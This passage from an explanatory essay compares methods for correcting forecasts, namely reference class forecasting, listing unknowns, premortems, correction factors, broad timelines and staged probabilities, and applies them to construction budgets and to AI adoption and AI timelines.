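I think this is weaker support than it looks. Alexander also expects small effects at this point, because he thinks AI can't yet do most office jobs and his diffusion gap hasn't begun. The early dip of a productivity J-curve would look much the same. The data are evidence against the expectation that today's models would transform most firms by 2026, but they don't yet show what firms will do with much more capable ones.

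### What would change each side's mind

Narayanan and Kapoor already expect rapid progress on benchmarks, so another record shouldn't change their minds. They are more interested in what AI agents can do on long, realistic projects. In May 2026 they examined Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. They criticised Google for not releasing the code or checking how much of it the agents had copied, but agreed that the experiment added to the evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. They are developing tests meant to give early warning when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields.

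Their thesis is about what people do with capable AI, so its real test would come only after AI had passed those earlier tests. They would have to reconsider if AI's share of working hours went from a few percent to a third within a few years, or if hospitals, insurers and law firms all reorganised around it soon after a new model came out. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

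To change his mind, Alexander would have to see AI that can clearly do most office jobs go largely unused for a decade, even where regulators don't block it. Nobody can observe that yet. Barnett's forecast of 5% growth can't be tested yet either, and it could look reasonable until about 2040.

The time it takes to install AI in a firm would give an earlier answer. Suppose OpenAI's engineers now need a year to fit its models into a large manufacturer's work. If the next two generations of models cut that to a month, with the AI doing most of the installation, Alexander's argument would look much stronger. If it still took a year because the engineers spent most of that time waiting for managers, lawyers and safety inspectors, Narayanan and Kapoor would have good reason to keep expecting decades.

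## Methods for correcting a forecast

Since 2004, anyone asking the British government to fund a large transport project has had to correct for optimism by raising the cost estimate, by an amount that depends on how far similar projects overran. This method, called reference class forecasting, makes the outside view a routine step in planning. Researchers have tested it on many building projects, but there is much less evidence that it, or any other correction, works for new technologies.

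### Reference class forecasting

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps for correcting a forecast. The forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project. They then work out how often those projects overran and by how much. Finally, they raise the new estimate until the chance of staying within budget is as high as the funder wants.

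The British government's first set of increases, or uplifts, came from these classes:

| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |

Consultants first used the uplifts in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added £64 million for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Applying the rail uplifts to the basic cost gave a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, or £400 million for an 80% chance. The consultants concluded that the promoters' figure was optimistic.

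The method seems to have made British budgets more realistic. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, a study of 107 major projects, found that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners began using it. The projects didn't necessarily cost less to build, since the average overrun would have fallen by the same amount if planners had raised every budget by 31% and spent as much as before.

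Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 61 articles in *Reference class forecasting* and found substantial but mixed support for the method. Bayram and Al-Jibouri tested it on 420 public buildings in Turkey. It gave the most accurate forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once a detailed design existed. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that it beat two standard methods on 23 construction projects. In an earlier test, though, it did better only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

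Other results were less favourable. Themsen followed a Danish megaproject and found that the method didn't improve its cost estimates. Jenkins and colleagues applied the method to 57 dams that the World Bank had financed, and found that it would have stopped some that lost money but also some that were worth building.

Reference class forecasting adds little when the original forecasts are good. Fridgeirsson (2016), in *Reference Class Forecasting in Icelandic Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found that 65 road projects cost on average only 6% more than Iceland's road agency had estimated. He called his results inconclusive. The agency made these estimates after the decision to build, a stage at which Swedish projects also overran by only about 7%. The same Icelandic roads cost on average 27% more than the winning contractors had estimated. The winner's curse would produce that gap if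 the agency tended to choose low bids.

An uplift based on past overruns allows for an ordinary amount of bad luck, because those overruns include the cost of the old projects' own surprises. It can't allow for a kind of trouble that none of those projects met. Some critics, including Peter Love and his colleagues, are therefore only partly right to object that past data can't account for unknown unknowns. The critics also point out that sponsors can cheat. A sponsor who knows that officials will add 57%, and who wants the final figure to be £100 million, can submit an estimate of £64 million.

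Most of these studies are about construction costs. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, a 2017 review by Prater and others found no statistically validated tests of the method outside engineering. There is some indirect evidence from political forecasting. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) found that an hour of training halved forecasters' overconfidence over the following year. But the training also covered averaging several opinions, using statistical models and recognising common biases, so we can't tell how much the outside view contributed.

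### One question and three reference classes

Choosing a reference class is much harder for a new technology. Suppose that at the end of 2026, 10% of insurers let AI settle most of their household claims, and a software seller predicts that half will do so by the end of 2029. A forecaster could check that date against past predictions about AI, the spread of general-purpose technologies (which many industries use for many purposes, as with electricity), or the spread of consumer software.

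| Reference class | Past cases | When half of insurers would use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Past AI predictions | None of the 18 executives' predictions about self-driving cars that were due by the end of 2025 came true, on Brooks's strict scoring | Probably after 2029, but the class gives no date |
| General-purpose technologies | At their estimated pace, electric motors took about 16 years to go from 10% of factory power to 50% | About 2042 |
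| Consumer software | 40% of US adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product | About 2028 or 2029 |

Each class resembles the insurance question in one way. The car executives, like the software seller, had products to sell. Factory owners had to reorganise their work before motors paid off, as insurers would have to reorganise their claims departments. Chatbots reached people over the internet without new buildings, as the claims software would. Consumer software is probably the weakest comparison, because a person can try a chatbot without changing anyone else's job.

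The answer also depends on which AI predictions go into the first class. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, all nine milestones that AI reached by the following year came earlier than the median forecast. A forecaster who used those predictions would conclude that the seller's date was too late. Self-driving cars are the better match because insurers need a reliable product, while most of the survey's milestones needed only a demonstration.

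A narrower class doesn't always solve the problem. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which Servranckx and others matched projects on more features. The forecasts became more accurate, but each class had fewer projects, which made the results less reliable. A really new technology may have no projects left in its class. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power plant, so Brown, Lux and Cowan propose comparing fusion with other projects that were equally novel and complex. RAND found that cost estimates for industrial plants were worse when more of the technology was new, which supports that idea.

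If two classes seem equally suitable, averaging their dates can be misleading. The dates for chatbots and electric motors average to about 2035, which neither class supports, so it would be better to give a range from 2028 to 2042 or later. The forecaster can narrow the range once the technology has its own adoption record. If AI in claims departments spread as fast as AI use of any kind is now spreading among US firms, it would go from 10% to half of insurers by about spring 2031. That rate is probably too fast for a change this large, though, because it counts firms that used AI even once in two weeks.

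### Listing unknowns before stating confidence

Forecasters can also write down what they don't know before saying how sure they are. In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues tested this in three studies with general-knowledge questions.

In the first, 134 students chose between two answers to each question and estimated their chance of being right. On three of the questions they also gave reasons for their confidence, and later rated each reason from 1 (about something known) to 7 (about something unknown). On those questions their confidence averaged 67.4%, but they were right only 62.2% of the time. For each extra point on the scale, a student's overconfidence was about 3.8 percentage points lower. This is only a correlation, and students who already felt unsure may have been more likely to mention what they didn't know.

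The second study was an experiment in which 254 people answered harder questions, each with four possible answers. One group named two missing facts that would have helped them choose. Another group gave two reasons why a different answer might be right, an older technique for reducing overconfidence.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
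| No prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Listed unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Argued for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |

In the third study, 250 people answered ten questions without a prompt and ten with one. Listing unknowns reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8, while arguing for another answer reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4. Walters and colleagues call listing unknowns the more effective technique. It lowered confidence more, but the difference in overconfidence could be due to chance in both experiments.

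The third study also suggests that listing unknowns reduces overconfidence where it exists, rather than lowering confidence about everything. On subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in food, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 15.3 points to 6.8. On the other subjects it hardly changed. The difference between these two effects was not quite statistically significant.

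People can list only the unknowns they can recognise. Walters and colleagues give the example of someone judging whether a country has nuclear weapons who has never heard of enriched uranium. No prompt would lead that person to ask whether the country has any. Similarly, no prompt would lead an insurance developer who knows nothing about regulation to ask about it.

A short list of unknowns may also work better than a long one. Walters and colleagues asked for only two in the second study, and the earlier research on ease of recall suggests that a long search for reasons can backfire. None of the participants in these studies were forecasting a date. A forecaster who lists unknowns and becomes less sure has a good reason to widen the range of dates, but not necessarily to move it later.

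### Premortems

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. Klein (2007) argues in *Performing a Project Premortem* that this makes it safer for people with doubts to speak up. The leader describes the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each person then writes down every reason they can think of, including any they might normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading the reasons aloud, and the leader changes the plan to address them.

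In *The premortem*, Collins describes a team that was developing software to help the military plan air campaigns. Someone who had been silent until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. A premortem is well suited to finding obstacles like this one, which some of the team knew about but the plan left out.

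Collins calls the academic evidence thin. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined that an event had already happened came up with about 30% more reasons for it, but nobody checked whether the reasons were good. Klein's article wrongly cites the experiment as showing a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons.

In the most useful test, Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a real past case without saying how it had turned out. Small teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Expert judges found that teams using a premortem identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams also identified more of the surprises that had occurred in the real project.

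Other experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) also found a drop in confidence among 53 students. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing a premortem in a group lowered confidence no more than doing one alone.

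Lower confidence doesn't always lead to a better plan. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted sports results or set themselves goals. Those who imagined failing became less confident, but they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and were no more likely to try to improve their results. The industrial companies RAND studied also tended to blame outside events.

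None of these experiments tested whether a premortem makes predicted dates more accurate. A premortem probably helps more with finding obstacles than with estimating how long they will take to fix.

### Multiplying by a fixed factor

The simplest correction is to multiply every forecast by the average past error. As with RAND's weapons schedules, this removes the bias if the future resembles the past, but individual forecasts remain imprecise.

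A fixed correction factor can remove the average error and still leave large errors on individual projects. Adding 6% to every estimate for the Icelandic roads would have brought the average overrun to about zero. But one project cost 118% more than its original estimate, so it would still have cost more than twice the corrected figure. Another cost 36% less than its original estimate and would have come in about 40% below the corrected one. RAND's equation for industrial plants can do better than a fixed factor because its correction depends on how new the technology is and how well the company has defined the project.

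A larger correction factor makes a forecast less likely to be exceeded, but not more accurate. With a 57% uplift, about four in five British rail projects should stay within budget, so most of the budgets will be too high. This is reasonable for a funder with no spare money, but someone who wants to know the most likely cost needs a smaller uplift. Generous budgets can also lead contractors to spend the reserve simply because it exists.

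Forecasters can also easily correct the same forecast twice. The Edinburgh consultants applied the 57% uplift to the basic cost of £255 million. Had they applied it to the promoters' total, which already included £64 million for contingencies and optimism, they would have got about £500 million instead of £400 million. Similarly, if an engineer adds 50% to a ten-month plan without saying so, and a manager then adds 50% to the result, the plan becomes 22.5 months.

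Correcting for optimism will make a forecast less accurate if it was not too optimistic in the first place. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) describes a study by Kelly and Mandel in which training helped overconfident intelligence analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. AI forecasts carry a similar risk. In 2022, researchers' median date for AI that could prove theorems fit for top journals was 2037, 15 years away. Multiplying that wait by 1.5 would have moved the date to about 2044, but AI reached the milestone by 2026. A factor above one makes sense for a developer's promise of a finished product, but recent forecasts of when AI will first be able to do something have often needed a factor below one.

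### Broad timelines

A forecaster who doesn't know which way to correct a date can give a wide range instead. Toby Ord, who helped devise the correction for flawed models, argues for this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress.

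Ord gives two reasons for such a wide range. Well-informed people disagree strongly about the date, so anyone who settles on a range of only a few years has to assume most of the others are wrong. Many of those people are also very unsure themselves. For example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting advanced AI soon, gives 2028 as the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

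A forecast that gives only a single year leaves out most of the forecaster's uncertainty. Ord thinks people treat such a date as the moment they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. He expects this to happen to *AI 2027*, which many people took as a firm prediction.

Disagreement among experts is an imperfect guide to how wide a range should be. The experts may all share a mistake, which would make even the full range of their views too narrow. Some may also deserve more weight than others. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, for example, subject experts forecast AI benchmark results better than superforecasters did. An interval of 97 years would also be hard to prove wrong. But Ord mainly wants to improve planning, and a wide range can help with that even if nobody can score it for decades.

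He warns planners not to pick whichever date suits them just because the experts can't rule it out. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't plan as if it won't erupt. He also warns them not to wait until the date becomes clear, since by then it may be too late to do much.

Ord recommends preparing for early arrival somewhat more than its probability would suggest, because people would be least ready for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on the risks of AI focus too much on early arrival and neglect projects that take years to pay off, such as founding a research field or training students.

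He illustrates this with a book that needs about five years to have an effect. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If the book would be worth 100 units if it came out in time, and a few quick articles would be worth 60, the book is still the better choice, with an expected value of 80. Someone who treated an early date as certain would write the articles, but that is the better choice only if the chance of early arrival is above 40%.

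One objection is that early work deserves even more priority than this, because few people are doing it now and much of it would still be useful if AI came late. Ord accepts that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for these factors.

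Planners also have to consider how the world will change before transformative AI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, today's companies and political leaders will probably still matter, but by 2035 different companies may lead the industry, and unemployment may have changed what the public wants from regulators. Ord therefore advises people who plan for late arrival to rely less on the details of the present.

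### Forecasting by stages

A forecaster can also split one vague date into stages and give each a probability. Suppose someone in 2026 is forecasting when an AI system will handle disputed insurance claims from start to finish. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier stages went to plan.

| Stage | Chance of this stage | Chance of getting this far on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory demonstrates the system by 2028 | 80% | 80% |
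| A product follows within two years | 60% | 48% |
| Half the industry uses it within five more years | 30% | 14% |

The last figure is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144. A forecaster can therefore think a demonstration very likely but the whole sequence unlikely to happen on schedule. Separating the stages also helps the forecaster judge how much a piece of news should change the forecast. If a laboratory demonstrated the system tomorrow, the first probability would become 100%, but the last figure would rise only to 18%. If insurers were twice as likely to adopt the system as expected, the last figure would double to 29%.

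The 14% is the chance that every stage meets its schedule. The chance that half the industry will use the system by 2035 is higher, because the product could come a year late and then spread unusually fast. If there is a 10% chance of reaching half the industry by 2035 when some stage misses its schedule, the overall chance is 0.144 + (0.856 × 0.1), or about 23%.

Critics of this approach object that multiplying enough stages can make anything look unlikely. Ten stages with an 80% chance each give only an 11% chance overall. That figure is correct if all ten stages are necessary and each 80% assumes the earlier stages succeeded. But people often estimate each stage separately, which can make the result much too low.

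Suppose a technology is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, each of three stages has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. The chance that all three succeed is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 38%. Multiplying the average chance for each stage, 60%, three times gives only 22%, because it ignores that success at one stage is evidence that the technology is easy. A forecaster should therefore give the second stage a 75% chance if the first succeeds, and the third an 84% chance if the first two succeed.

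Some stages may also be unnecessary. A new insurer, for example, would have no old claims department to reorganise, and a developer could release a product without a separate demonstration. These alternative routes add to the total chance, so a forecaster who multiplies the probabilities along a single path will underestimate it.

An unlisted stage has the opposite effect. If the regulator must approve the system and the forecaster forgot this, 14% is too high. The number of stages can also influence people's judgment, as the number of branches did in the fault-tree experiments. A forecaster can check for this by estimating the final outcome directly before looking at the product of the stages. If the direct estimate is 40% and the stages give 23% after allowing for delays, at least one is wrong. The forecaster can then look for a missing route, a forgotten obstacle or a stage they judged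 in isolation.
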